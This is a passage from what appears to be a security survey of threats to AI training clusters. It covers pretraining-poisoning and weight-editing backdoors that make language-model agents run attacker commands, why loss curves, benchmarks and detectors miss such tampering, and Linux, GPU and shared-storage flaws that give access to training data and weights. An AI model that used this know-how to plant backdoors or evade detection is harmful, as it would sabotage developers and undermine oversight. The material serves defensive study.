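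Whether such backdoors survive later training was less clear. When Souly and colleagues further trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found a more durable kind. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Most of the successful poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note about a software fix, stating that a certain kind of file path called for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script that the attacker can change at any time.

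The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained such a path. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of a file path, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the one that produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000, based on their count of 2,500 at one two-hundredth of the main poisoning rate. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single run. An outsider would have to publish half a million documents and get them past the developer's filters, while someone who can write to the stored dataset could add them all at once after filtering. Access to the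 cluster may save an attacker little effort when only a few documents are needed, but it could determine whether an attack like this one is practical.

### Editing the saved weights

An attacker who can write to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers developed early methods for doing this because later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors planted through data. A newer method, BadEdit, inserts a backdoor by changing a few layers, as other tools do to correct a single fact in a model.

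In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) made a language model write a command after a trigger by changing fewer than ten neurons. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and some in the last layer have almost no influence on ordinary text. The team rewrote one of these for each token of the command. Each rewritten neuron stays inactive until the trigger has appeared and the model has reached that neuron's place in the command, and then pushes the model to write its token. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found the core idea on its own in February 2026.

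In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for running terminal commands, the edit changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. With 23 example sessions, the edit made the model predict the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the others. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. It predicted the command in 51% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. These rates measure whether the model's predictions matched the command in recorded sessions. An agent acting freely might produce the command less often.

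In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model planted a backdoor in small models in 16.5 minutes on one consumer GPU, for $1.74. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests a harder task, in which the editing model receives the weights and an instruction but can't run the model it is changing.

Zeng and colleagues consider edits made shortly before a model goes into use, which on the example cluster means changing `weights.safetensors`. An edit to `step-5000.pt` would also have to survive the rest of the training run. It might, because training barely adjusts neurons that stay inactive, but many runs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would gradually weaken the edit.

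### Whether anyone would notice

Developers watch the loss, a measure of the model's error, throughout a training run. Reshuffling would be hard to miss on a plot of the loss, since the image models stopped learning. Sorting examples from easy to hard would also make the loss climb from batch to batch within each epoch.

The damage from reordering whole batches is less obvious. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy was over 99%, compared with 95.5% in the normal run, but test accuracy was about 11 points lower than normal. Someone who watched only the training figures would have thought the run was going unusually well. Training figures can hide the damage in this way only when the model trains on the same data repeatedly. A language model that trains on each text once is always measured on new text, so a similar loss of ability would show up in its training loss.

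Small amounts of poison hardly affect any of these figures, because almost every batch is clean when 0.00016% of the tokens are poisoned. Ordinary benchmarks don't help much in detecting tampering either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The edited Qwen model solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks and the original solved 41, but with one attempt per task, a gap of that size could be chance.

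Faulty hardware can also change a model's weights with little effect on the loss. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such corruption. In pretraining, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart. In the worst case, the error in a single update was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

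Fine-tuning gave similar results. On a reading-comprehension test, models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most about 6% of answers. Shuffling the data with a different seed on the healthy machine changed 6.7% of answers. An attacker who picks the seed could therefore change individual answers while leaving overall accuracy about the same, although the experiment doesn't show that anyone could control which answers change.

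Some hardware faults do more damage. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every answer on that test wrong. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the size of the immediate disturbance is a poor predictor of the harm, because some errors fade during training while others bias later updates.

Such faults are common enough that an engineer who finds a strange result in a large run has good reason to suspect a faulty chip before sabotage, which helps a saboteur avoid suspicion. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

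Methods for catching hardware faults can also miss poisoned data. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for signs such as brief spikes in the loss or the gradient, and then recompute the latest training step. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues suggest running a spare copy of one part of the job and comparing the gradients. Both approaches help when a chip miscalculates, but a healthy chip that receives the same poisoned batch will produce the same poisoned update, so the comparison will find no fault. To detect the poisoning, the second computation would have to fetch the data again from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

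Rerunning part of the training is more informative if the results are exactly repeatable. Ma and colleagues achieved this on single machines with a compiler that fixes the order of operations, and all their healthy machines gave identical results. Without such measures, tiny rounding differences can make two untampered runs diverge, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

Inspecting the weights can reveal some edits. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights and needs no clean copy for comparison. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints but flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. They also asked two AI models to examine each checkpoint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and gave no verdict on the rest, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% and wrongly cleared 41%. The detector had learned from edits made by the same method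 to the same three base models, so it may do worse against an attacker who uses another method. A signed record of the original file would show whether someone had changed it later, whatever method they used.

### From small experiments to a real cluster

The evidence on data order and dropout comes from small classifiers, mostly for images. Yuan and colleagues believe that dropout attacks do more damage to larger models, but they used a different dataset for each model size, so the difference could come from the data. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues up to 4 billion, while the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, which suggests that tests on small models may understate the danger of this type of attack. There is no comparable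 trend to go by for data order in language models.

A larger model wouldn't change what the attacker needs to control. On the example cluster with the shared Python environment, a researcher would have these options without exploiting any flaw in Linux:

| Tampering | What the attacker must control | How a researcher could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | the sequence in which examples reach the model | edit `loader.py` |
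| Dropout | a random choice inside a training library | replace a package in `/shared/env` |
| Added text | some of the text the model learns from | publish it on the web, or add it through `loader.py` |
| Edited weights | a checkpoint or the final weights | edit `loader.py`, which runs with `trainbot`'s rights |

One writable directory makes all four possible. A researcher who can edit `loader.py` can also use that access to edit seven neurons, and so has little reason to struggle with data order unless the developer checks the weights more carefully than the code. Without write access to that directory and its files, the researcher could still publish poisoned text on the web and hope the developer collected it. The other options would require a way around the file permissions, such as a flaw that lets an ordinary user become root.

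## Research on whether an ordinary user can become root

In 2026 researchers published a series of flaws that let an ordinary Linux user become root. Most were in the kernel, which enforces file permissions, so correct permissions gave no protection. One of them, Copy Fail, also threatened training data directly, because it changed the in-memory copies of files, which training programs often read.

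### Copy Fail

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) with the help of an AI tool, and the firm made it public on 29 April 2026. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that an ordinary user could change four bytes at a time in the page cache of any file they were allowed to read. The user chose the file, the position and the new bytes, and could repeat the change as often as necessary. Other programs on the machine then received the altered copy of the file.

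Three kernel changes, each reasonable on its own, combined to cause this flaw. In 2011, developers added an encryption routine for network traffic that used the caller's output area as scratch space. This was harmless as long as only other parts of the kernel called the routine. In 2015, ordinary programs gained a way to pass cached file contents to the kernel's encryption routines without copying them first, and an update to the 2011 routine made it write four bytes past the end of its output. In 2017, a change meant to save work placed some of those cached pages in the area that the routines could write to, so the 2011 routine could write its four extra bytes into a cached file.

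The kernel's encryption code made these writes without going through the code that handles writing to files, so the kernel did not check them against the file's permissions. This violated Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be impossible to bypass.

A few Linux programs run with root's rights no matter who starts them. One is `su`, which switches to another account after asking for a password. Every user can read the program's file, and Im showed that a user who altered the cached copy of `su` could use it to get root access without a password.

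Earlier flaws of this kind were harder to use. Dirty Cow, from 2016, depended on winning a race between two operations and sometimes crashed the machine, and Dirty Pipe, from 2022, worked only on certain kernel versions. Copy Fail did not depend on timing, and the same 732-byte script gave Theori's team root on current versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. The flaw was present in essentially every distribution shipped since 2017. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* advised administrators to patch shared Linux machines and container hosts as soon as possible. According to Borecraft (2026), a personal guide to the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as actively exploited two days after publication.

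The file on disk stayed intact because the kernel did not mark the altered pages as dirty and so never wrote them to storage. In a second post, Im lists checks that miss such a change, including container image scans, scans that read the disk directly, and file-integrity monitors that compare checksums of the disk. Software that inspects the memory of running programs can in principle catch it.

Where the check runs probably matters more than that list suggests. A checksum program that reads the file normally on the affected node should receive the altered copy from the page cache and report a mismatch. If the program reads the disk directly or runs on another machine, it will read the original.

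### What this implies for a cached dataset

Im's demonstrations altered programs, not training data, so the effect on a dataset is inferred. In the example cluster, every account can read `tokens.bin` but only root can change it. A researcher who could run code on a compute node with an unpatched kernel should have been able to change tokens in that node's cached copy. The model would then be trained on different text, even though the file on shared storage would still match its checksum.

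Token files often use two or four bytes per token, so each write would change one or two tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model totaled about 420,000 tokens, so an attacker would need at least 210,000 writes to insert them. This would be tedious by hand, but a program could do it easily.

Keeping the changes in place would be harder. Each node has its own page cache, so an alteration on one node would affect only the data that node reads. The altered page would also have to stay in memory until the training program used it. Because the page is not marked as dirty, the kernel can discard it whenever memory runs short, and the next read would fetch the original from storage. An attacker would have far more time on nodes like those in the Lablup study, which worked largely from memory, than on nodes that read everything once. The flaw also may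 not work on files from every network file system, since they don't all manage cached pages the same way.

Some training programs don't get their data from the page cache. They may request direct reads from the kernel, move data straight from storage to the GPU, or download it from an object store into their own memory. Altering a cached page would not affect the data these programs receive.

The code that handles the data would still be exposed, because programs and their libraries normally load through the page cache. Im demonstrated this with two containers on one machine. The first altered the cached copy of a Python library file, and the second, an unrelated service built on the same base image, loaded the altered version. On the example cluster, a researcher on an unpatched node could have altered the cached copy of `loader.py` before a job loaded it, even if root owned `/shared/env`.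 The altered code would then have run with `trainbot`'s rights.

An attacker who becomes root on a node can change the training program's memory directly and doesn't need to alter the cache. But altering only the cache leaves little evidence, because the attacker never has to become root or change a stored file, and a restart erases the altered pages.

### A test with rootless containers

A container can limit what an intruder gains from becoming root. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a test by a blogger who works on the build machines of GNOME, a Linux desktop project. The blogger ran the public exploit on an unpatched Fedora system inside a "rootless" container, which an ordinary user starts without administrator rights. The kernel translates account numbers for such a container, and in this test root (number 0) inside the container corresponded to user 1000, an ordinary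 account, outside it.

The exploit produced a root prompt inside the container. On the host, however, this "root" had only the rights of user 1000, so it could not change system files or interfere with other users' processes. This makes it harder for an attacker to take control of the whole node.

Rootless containers do much less to protect shared files. The write to the page cache succeeded in this test too, and the blogger added a day later that other containers built from the same image could run the altered program. By the same logic, a rootless container with read access to a dataset could have changed the cached copy.

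The test also covered only the published exploit. Two weeks later, Im showed that an attacker in an ordinary container could become root on the host by altering the cached copy of the program that starts containers. The attacker then had to wait until the host ran that program again. For customers who need strong isolation, Theori recommends separate virtual machines, because these don't share a page cache.

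### Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and later flaws

Lee's discovery prompted another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the kernel. Kim found two, one in code for encrypted network traffic and one in RxRPC, a network protocol used by the AFS file system. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, each fails on some distributions because of their default settings, but the combination, called Dirty Frag, gave root on every major distribution Kim tested. InfoQ suggests that such flaws survived for years because reviewers of this code mostly check whether the cryptography is correct rather than where the memory it writes to came from.

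Kim reported Dirty Frag to the kernel's security team on 30 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes how news of it got out before patches were ready, so Kim published the details and a working exploit at the request of the Linux distributions' maintainers. By then, Microsoft had seen limited activity that could have come from attackers using Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

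Fragnesia followed within a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access* reports that Kim described it as an unintended side effect of one of the Dirty Frag patches. According to the kernel developers' description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026), the encryption code checked for a marker that distinguishes a file's memory from memory the code may overwrite. Other code dropped this marker when it merged pieces of network data, so the encryption code again overwrote cached file pages.

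Several more flaws followed before the end of November. The table shows what is known about the fixes when each flaw became public or reached the news.

| Date (2026) | Flaw | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Copy Fail | in the main kernel source since 1 April; distributions shipped it in the days after publication |
| 7 May | Dirty Frag | none; AlmaLinux shipped updates on 8 May, and kernel developers fixed the second flaw by 10 May |
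| 13 May | Fragnesia | proposed the same day but not yet merged; some distributions shipped their own |
| 25 June | CVE-2026-53266 | available |
| October | TCP flaw | missing from Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux |
| 26 October | one of six flaws reported together | not yet merged, although a working root exploit was public |

The June flaw, described in Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026), belongs to the same family as Copy Fail. Code that rewrites addresses in network packets could write into a cached file page, but the attacker also had to be able to configure certain network filters.

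The October TCP flaw may be more serious because an attacker may not need a user account. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that Anthropic exploited it to run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. A severity score of 9.8 out of 10 usually means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without logging in. The entry for 26 October comes from *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026).

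Some of the year's flaws did not involve the page cache. *A single character could be enough to let hackers crack your Linux* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June on an error introduced by a single stray character. In November, *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered NFS2ROOT, a 12-year-old memory error that lets attackers gain extra rights. According to *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026), a team at Seoul National University used another flaw, Bad Epoll, to go from ordinary user to root and received $92,337 from Google's reward programme. The size of that reward suggests that finding a new route to root still took scarce skill, although using a published one takes very little.

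Kernel developers often respond quickly. They merged the fix for Copy Fail nine days after Theori reported it. But a patch protects a cluster only once administrators install it, which normally means restarting every node. If an administrator had installed each of the three spring fixes two weeks after its flaw became public, the cluster would have had at least one publicly known route to root for four weeks, from 29 April to 27 May. With a 30-day delay, that period would have lasted until 12 June.

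Delays of that length are plausible on a training cluster, because restarting the nodes interrupts the run and administrators want to test a new kernel with the GPU and network drivers first. For that reason, the Apertus engineers had to work around a kernel error that developers had fixed years earlier.

Administrators can protect a machine sooner by disabling the faulty part of the kernel, if nobody needs it. However, the workaround for Copy Fail did not protect against Dirty Frag. The workaround for Dirty Frag also blocked Fragnesia, but it disables some encrypted network connections and may break access to AFS. InfoQ adds that administrators should clear the page cache when they apply it, because any alterations already in memory would otherwise remain, although clearing the cache also destroys the evidence.

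### Whether AI is making such flaws more common

Lee had noticed that ordinary programs could pass cached file pages to the kernel's encryption code, and suspected that few people had looked for flaws there. Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, then searched that part of the kernel for about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most serious finding. The tool's instructions included Lee's observation about cached pages of read-only files, so a person had supplied much of the idea. Im writes that the same scan found another way for users to gain extra rights. Theori sells security services and benefits from making its tool look good, but the flaw is real.

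InfoQ describes a search with less guidance, in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Code go through every source file in the kernel using a simple loop and no special tools. Claude Code found five flaws, including a 23-year-old error that attackers could exploit over the network. Kernel maintainers told him that AI-generated reports used to be mostly noise, but that security lists now received five to ten valid ones a day.

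In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis mostly found no rise in published vulnerabilities after Anthropic and OpenAI started their bug-finding programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, although a rise would be expected if AI tools were finding so many flaws. The firm counted the vulnerabilities published each quarter in NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs), PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and saw no clear change. Results for the Linux kernel were mixed. August 2026 was on course to set a monthly record for published vulnerabilities, but June was close to the long-term median, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

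The two exceptions were members of Project Glasswing, which published significantly more vulnerabilities than comparable organisations, and NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, for which the overall count also rose. The analysts are cautious about both. Glasswing members have a reason to advertise their bug fixes, and AI software changes quickly and has many more users than before, which could explain a rise without any help from AI. The analysts also report running many tests that found no significant difference, which makes an occasional significant result less surprising.

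The counts may lag behind discoveries. Nanos and colleagues suggest that human reviewers can't keep up with the reports, so flaws may be published long after they are found. Their article appeared at the end of August, before the flaws of October and November.

More importantly for a training cluster, these counts give a flaw like Copy Fail the same weight as a minor bug, even though an attacker needs only one working route to root. Copy Fail was exploitable for nearly nine years before anyone reported it, and a low vulnerability count during that time would not have meant that clusters were safe. Finding and fixing more old flaws could make the kernel safer in the long run but leave clusters that patch slowly in more danger for now, because attackers can learn from every published fix where to look.

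### A privileged helper that trusted a container

Users can also become root without a flaw in the kernel. CVE-2025-23266, for example, was a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. To connect a container to the GPU, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host as root shortly before the container starts.

Nanos and colleagues explain that this helper inherited settings from the container's image, which the user may have built. One of those settings can tell a program to load extra code as it starts, so the helper could load code from the user's image and run it as root on the host. The flaw was in which code the helper loaded, not in the kernel, which correctly allowed root to run a program.

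This flaw is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, but here the helper accepted code from the user, not just a file name. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 by preventing such settings from reaching the helper, but SemiAnalysis found unpatched copies on rented machines in 2026. In those tests, the intruder got root only on a virtual machine, and the analysts did not try to break out of it.

This flaw matters for clusters like Alps, where ordinary users can bring their own container images, so an attacker would not have needed any unusual permission to exploit a vulnerable version of the toolkit.

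### Faults in GPU memory

Permissions also depend on memory keeping the values stored in it. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads the same row of cells repeatedly and very rapidly, neighbouring rows can lose charge and some of their bits can flip. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They found eight in the four sections of memory they tested. A single flip in the part of a weight that sets its order of magnitude cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 0.1%. That was the worst result in 50 attempts, though eight attempts were usually enough to ruin the classifier. Two of the four flips they tried on models hit less important bits and did almost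 no damage. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim and did not become root.

Attacks that reached root followed in 2026. A GPU keeps page tables, which list the parts of memory each program may use. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an ordinary program flipped a bit in its own page table, which let it rewrite the table and reach all of the GPU's memory. The program could then read another user's model weights.

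To get from there to root on the computer itself, the team used a weakness in NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the kernel. The driver accepted messages from the GPU without checking their sizes, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could use a false message to overwrite kernel memory. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that this worked even with the IOMMU switched on, unlike the two GPU attacks that other teams had published shortly before. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. It didn't stop this attack because the GPU was allowed to use the driver's message area.

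GPUBreach assumed that the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that can repair one wrong bit and detect two. It takes up about 6% of the card's memory and slows some programs by up to 10%. Two cloud providers that the team checked left it off by default on such cards.

ECC protects less than NVIDIA's advice to enable it had implied. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused hundreds to thousands of times as many flips as before. Without ECC, the whole attack took about a minute on each of four GPU models. With ECC on, three flips close together could pass as a single correctable error. The team used this to become root on an A6000, after about four days of preparation and an attack of less than two minutes. They showed this on one card, where they found a single such undetected error. They also exploited errors that the card did detect, because it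 kept running for about 10 milliseconds before shutting down, but that version needed the IOMMU to be off.

These teams flipped bits only on cards with GDDR6 memory. Most of these cards are workstation models, which some clouds also rent out, but Schneier reports that GeForge, one of the two earlier attacks, also flipped bits on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Large language models usually train on server GPUs, which use HBM instead. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30 or on several newer cards without HBM. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test bench, so HBM isn't necessarily immune. Still, the failed attacks make GPU memory a much less likely route to root on a large training cluster than an unpatched kernel.

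The weakness in the driver does not depend on the type of memory. GPUBreach reproduced the driver half of the attack on an L4 server card by simulating the bit flips, and it worked on driver versions from 545 to 580. The paper recommends that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use. Otherwise, anyone who finds another way to take control of a GPU's memory could use the same weakness to become root.

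## Research on flaws in shared storage and machine-learning software

An attacker who becomes root on a compute node, for example through Copy Fail, controls only that machine. The checkpoints and final weights are usually on separate storage servers, whose kernels may be working correctly. Whether the attacker can reach those files depends on how the storage server identifies the user making each request.

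### How a storage server identifies users

Many Linux clusters share files through NFS, the Network File System. In its basic authentication scheme, AUTH_SYS, the client machine (here, a compute node) attaches a user number, a main group number and up to 16 other group numbers to each request. The server checks these numbers against the file's permissions. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, a 2022 internet standard by Myklebust and Lever, points out that no authority signs or verifies the numbers.

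An ordinary user can't send a false user ID through the normal route, because the node's kernel fills in the ID. The user could write a program that sends its own NFS requests, but a Linux server normally rejects them. According to the Linux manual's *exports(5)*, the server by default accepts basic NFS requests only from network ports below 1024, and on most systems only root can open those. The scheme therefore protects against an ordinary user until that user gains root access on some machine.

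Root on a node can switch to any other account without a password, and the kernel then attaches that account's number to its file requests. *File Permissions*, a page from an older Red Hat administrators' manual, warns that root on a client can reach any file on the share this way. Someone who connects a personal laptop to the storage network can do the same if the server accepts the laptop's address, because the owner has root on the laptop.

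By default, NFS servers use root squashing, which replaces user number 0 with an unprivileged number, normally 65534, so root on a compute node gets no special rights. Root squashing does not change other user numbers, so an attacker who switches from root to `trainbot` before opening a file sends `trainbot`'s number, and the server accepts it.

Suppose the example cluster uses basic NFS with root squashing, and an attacker has become root on one compute node. Root owns `train.py`, but the researchers can write to the shared Python environment.

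| Stored file | Who may change it | Can root on one node change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens.bin` | root | no |
| `train.py` | root | no |
| `loader.py` | the 40 researchers | yes, by posing as one of them |
| `step-5000.pt` | `trainbot` | yes, by posing as `trainbot` |
| `weights.safetensors` | `trainbot` | yes, by posing as `trainbot` |

Root squashing protects the stored dataset here because root owns it. Making root the owner of important files is an easy precaution on such a system. The attacker could still alter the node's cached copy of the dataset.

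Root squashing leaves another gap because the only group number it changes is 0. HvS-Consulting's *NFS Security* gives the example of Debian's file of hashed passwords, which belongs to root and group 42. A client that can reach the file can read it by claiming to belong to group 42.

If a server shares one directory of a larger file system, Linux doesn't by default check that each requested file is inside that directory. HvS-Consulting found that clients could then often reach files elsewhere on the same file system that the administrator never meant to share. The check is off by default because it causes problems when users rename open files. Putting the shared directory on its own file system prevents this unintended access.

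*Security for the NFSv4 Protocols* (Noveck, 2026), a draft revision of the NFS standards, says that AUTH_SYS identifies users but doesn't authenticate them. Noveck calls it a mistake that earlier standards described AUTH_SYS as "OPTIONAL", which implementers could easily take to mean harmless. The draft would advise clients against using AUTH_SYS without further protection, but would let existing systems continue doing so.

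### Kerberos and encrypted connections

Kerberos replaces the unproven number with a ticket. A central server, which knows each user's secret, issues tickets that expire, and the storage server checks the ticket. The Linux manual lists three levels for NFS: `krb5` proves who the user is, `krb5i` also detects altered messages, and `krb5p` encrypts them too.

With Kerberos, an intruder with root on a node can't pose as Lena on the storage server without one of her tickets, but can take any ticket stored on that node. A node that runs `trainbot`'s job needs some way to obtain `trainbot`'s tickets, so an intruder with root there can still act as `trainbot`. Kerberos would help most on nodes that run only ordinary researchers' jobs, and much less on the nodes that train the main model.

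Noveck notes that every implementation of the current NFS version must support Kerberos, although sites don't have to turn it on. Myklebust and Lever explain why many don't. Administrators have to provide keys for every client, including machines that exist only briefly. Cloud providers may also want to control machine identities while their customers manage their own users, but Kerberos usually requires one system for both. Training jobs that run for days also need someone to arrange for their Kerberos tickets to renew.

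Some sites use Kerberos for logins but still use AUTH_SYS for file access. This does not stop root from posing as other users, because the storage server never receives proof of the login.

Myklebust and Lever's standard adds TLS, the encryption that protects websites, to NFS connections. If both sides present certificates, the server can verify which machine is connecting, so an outsider's laptop can no longer pass for a compute node. The server still can't verify which user on that machine sent a request. If only the server has a certificate, it can't identify the machine either, and Myklebust and Lever write that this "leaves a critical security exposure". A Linux server with TLS switched on still accepts unencrypted connections unless the administrator forbids them.

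### Client restrictions in Lustre

Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers, spreads files over many servers. Administrators can sort its client machines into groups. For each group, they can limit root access, make the file system read-only or show only one directory tree, according to the Lustre Wiki's *UID/GID Mapping*.

Lustre can also translate user numbers so that two tenants' numbers never collide. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) gives each tenant 100,000 numbers. The server adds a fixed offset to whatever number the client sends:

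```
tenant 1:  root (0) → 100,000    user 1005 → 101,005
tenant 2:  root (0) → 200,000    user 1005 → 201,005
```

Tenant 1's machines can send numbers from 0 to 99,999, and none of them translates into tenant 2's range. Therefore, if the server puts one of tenant 1's nodes in the right group, root on that node can pose as tenant 1's users but not as tenant 2's.

Lustre traditionally uses a client's network address to decide which tenant it belongs to. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, says administrators can trust those addresses if users have no root access on the clients, or if the clients authenticate with Kerberos or a shared key. With shared keys, each tenant's machines hold a secret, so a machine that takes another tenant's address fails the check. Buisson (2019) presented shared keys as the alternative for sites that can't use Kerberos. They are simpler to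 run, but HPCwire's *Securing Lustre* (2016) reports that they authenticate machines, not users.

Buisson's newer method drops the address and identifies a tenant by its key alone. The Lustre Collective still lists weak tenant authentication among Lustre's problems. It also describes a setup, common on recent shared AI systems, in which all tenants use the same compute nodes and each container can access only its own tenant's directory. Isolation then depends entirely on the containers, so a kernel flaw that lets a user escape one could expose every tenant directory mounted on the node.

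Wang (2026), in *Managed Lustre*, proposes that the server enforce the boundary between projects. A client would authenticate with a token when it connects, and the server would tie that session to one project and refuse access to other projects' files. Wang writes that a user with root on the client could not bypass this. The design should protect other projects, but perhaps not colleagues within the same project.

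Wang rejects Kerberos because encrypting every message slows the file system. This objection applies most to the Kerberos level that encrypts messages and less to the level that only authenticates users. Wang's design gains speed by not signing messages after the first exchange, so it needs a network where nobody can insert messages into an existing connection. The developers expect to include the design in Lustre 2.18.

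### Local disks and shared caches

Every Linux machine has a directory, `/tmp`, where any account can create temporary files. A setting called the sticky bit stops users from deleting or renaming each other's files there, but it doesn't stop them from reading those files. Under common defaults, every account on the machine can read a new file, so a job that copies a restricted dataset to `/tmp` for speed may expose it to every other user of that node.

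These copies stay on the disk until something deletes them. Programs often delete their own copies, but a program that crashes may leave them behind, and the next job on the node may belong to another user. Slurm can run a cleanup script after every job or give each job a private `/tmp` that is deleted when the job ends, but administrators have to set up either option.

Teams also share caches of software packages, downloaded models and compiled GPU programs to avoid downloading hundreds of gigabytes twice. A cache that everyone can write to has the same weakness as `/shared/env` in the example.

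### Model files and dataset loaders that run code

Replacing a file does more harm when loading the file can run code, as it can with a pickle file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of these instructions can call a function by name with arguments from the file. Cloudpickle, an extension of the format, can also save functions that a researcher wrote, so a model and its data-preparation code can be stored in the same file.

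Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default rebuilt only arrays and a short list of other approved objects, which is all a file of weights needs. In April 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed that in versions before 2.6, a malicious file could run code even with this filter switched on.

The safetensors format avoids the problem more thoroughly, because it has no instructions to run. But it can't hold arbitrary Python objects, so a training program has to save some state, such as its position in the data, in another way. It also doesn't protect the weights, so someone who can overwrite a safetensors file can still plant a backdoor by editing a few neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did.

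A safe weights file may still come with unsafe code. Some models on the sharing site Hugging Face include Python files that define how the model works, and the site's Transformers library downloads and runs them if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Unless the user also specifies an exact version, the model's owner can later change the code that runs.

For years, Hugging Face's Datasets library also let a dataset include its own loading script, which ran on the user's machine. Version 4, released in 2025, dropped support for these scripts. A plain file of integers like `tokens.bin` does not carry the risk of running someone else's code, although the program that reads it still might.

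### MLflow's open temporary directories

MLflow is an open-source program for recording training experiments and managing the resulting models. Two flaws in it show how one wrong permission setting can let a user run code under someone else's account. Programmers often write Linux permissions as digits, one each for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is a sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing:

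```
0700   rwx------   only the owner can use the directory
0770   rwxrwx---   the owner's group can also add and replace files
0777   rwxrwxrwx   every account can add and replace files
```

MITRE's *Privilege Escalation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) describes CVE-2025-10279, a flaw in MLflow 2.20.3. MLflow built Python environments in a temporary directory with mode 0777, so another user could replace files in a new environment before the victim's program ran them. Safety's *PyPI* entry for the flaw adds that MLflow created the directory with a standard Python function that makes it private, then opened it to everyone. The developers probably did this so that worker programs running under other accounts could use the directory.

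The repair missed similar code elsewhere in MLflow. According to *CVE-2026-4137* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 3.11.0 still created a directory with mode 0777 for temporary files on shared NFS storage. They also put downloaded models in a directory with mode 0770.

Suppose `trainbot` on the example cluster runs an affected version of MLflow, which places a saved model in the open directory. The model file has the usual permissions, so only `trainbot` can edit it. But every account can write to the directory, which lacks the sticky bit that `/tmp` has, so any user could replace the model with their own pickle file. When the job loads that file, its code runs as `trainbot` and can read or overwrite the final weights.

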